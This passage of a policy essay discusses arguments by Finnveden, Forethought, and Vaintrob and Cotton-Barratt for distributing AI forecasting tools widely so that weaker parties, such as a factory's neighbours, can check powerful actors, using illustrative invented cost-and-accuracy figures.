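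Finnveden's first reason is that the worst outcomes would mostly be what he calls "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want humanity to die out or AI systems to seize control, but he believes many underestimate these risks. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to have accurate beliefs about it. This is the same hope Stuhlmüller has for careless users, applied to catastrophes that would also hurt the decision-makers.

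The argument is weaker for harm that the decision-maker escapes. When Exxon's managers cast doubt on their own scientists' accurate forecasts, they weren't making an unforced error, at least from the company's point of view. Finnveden also thinks that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. The experiments on wilful ignorance suggest that people do this often but not always.

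He points out that people may support better methods of finding the truth while they expect those methods to confirm what they believe, and oppose them once they learn otherwise. An oil company, for example, might have welcomed an independent forecasting system in 1975 and lobbied against it in 1990. If so, spreading the tools early helps, before anyone knows who will dislike the answers.

Finnveden separates understanding, such as forecasting and policy analysis, from building, such as programming, biological research and robotics. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance faster than building, because new technologies can cause accidents or help people make weapons. As a compromise, makers could distribute a forecasting tool widely and restrict a model that helps design viruses. A military planner would still benefit, though, since Finnveden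 counts geopolitical strategy as understanding.

Forethought also favours sharing its proposed foresight tools widely. Large organisations and intelligence agencies already know more than the public, partly because only they can pay for enough analysts. If many people had similar analyses, powerful organisations would find it harder to mislead them or to profit from what they don't know. At first, the public would benefit mainly through news articles, search engines or a neutral website that explained sensitive political events.

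Finnveden's checks work only if the tools reach people with opposing interests, such as tenants, opposition parties and the factory's neighbours. Wide use is not enough if all the users are on the same side of the market, as they were with landlords' pricing software.

Even then, one side may have better tools than the other. Forethought fears that the rich might buy better forecasts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise expect larger investments in computing to improve performance. They add that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power.

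How much this matters depends on how much extra spending improves accuracy, and on what the weaker side needs to know. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory spends $10,000 on computing to forecast its pollution, while the neighbours spend $10 and get an estimate that is off by 20%. If each tenfold increase in spending cuts the error by 20%, the factory's estimate is off by about 10% (20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each increase cuts the error by 60%, the factory's estimate is off by just over 1%.

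In a contest, the side with the better estimate has an advantage. If the two sides negotiate compensation, the factory knows more accurately what the damage is worth and can offer slightly too little. But if the neighbours only want to know whether their water is safe, and it contains ten times the legal limit of solvent, an error of 20% does them no harm. They can go to a regulator with an estimate far worse than the factory's, whereas before they had the tool they may have had no estimate at all.

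Distributing the tool widely should help most where outsiders need help detecting a harm and have somebody to report it to. It should help least in trading, bargaining and war, where each side gains by predicting slightly better than the other. It also does little for a factory's neighbours if the factory keeps its measurements secret, because they would still need water samples.

Makers could also give the weaker side more help, much as Ought meant to improve Elicit for altruistic users first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest joining institutions with important functions, such as democratic oversight, and helping them automate their work. They also want AI companies and governments to devote computing power to the most useful applications early. One organisation can usually start such efforts alone, whereas holding back a harmful tool often requires its competitors to agree.

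They admit that the head start might be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, because the market would soon have produced those anyway. It could be much longer for tools that few customers want to pay for. Software that checks a factory's emissions for the people living next to it is probably one, since the neighbours have little money and the factory's owners don't want to buy it.
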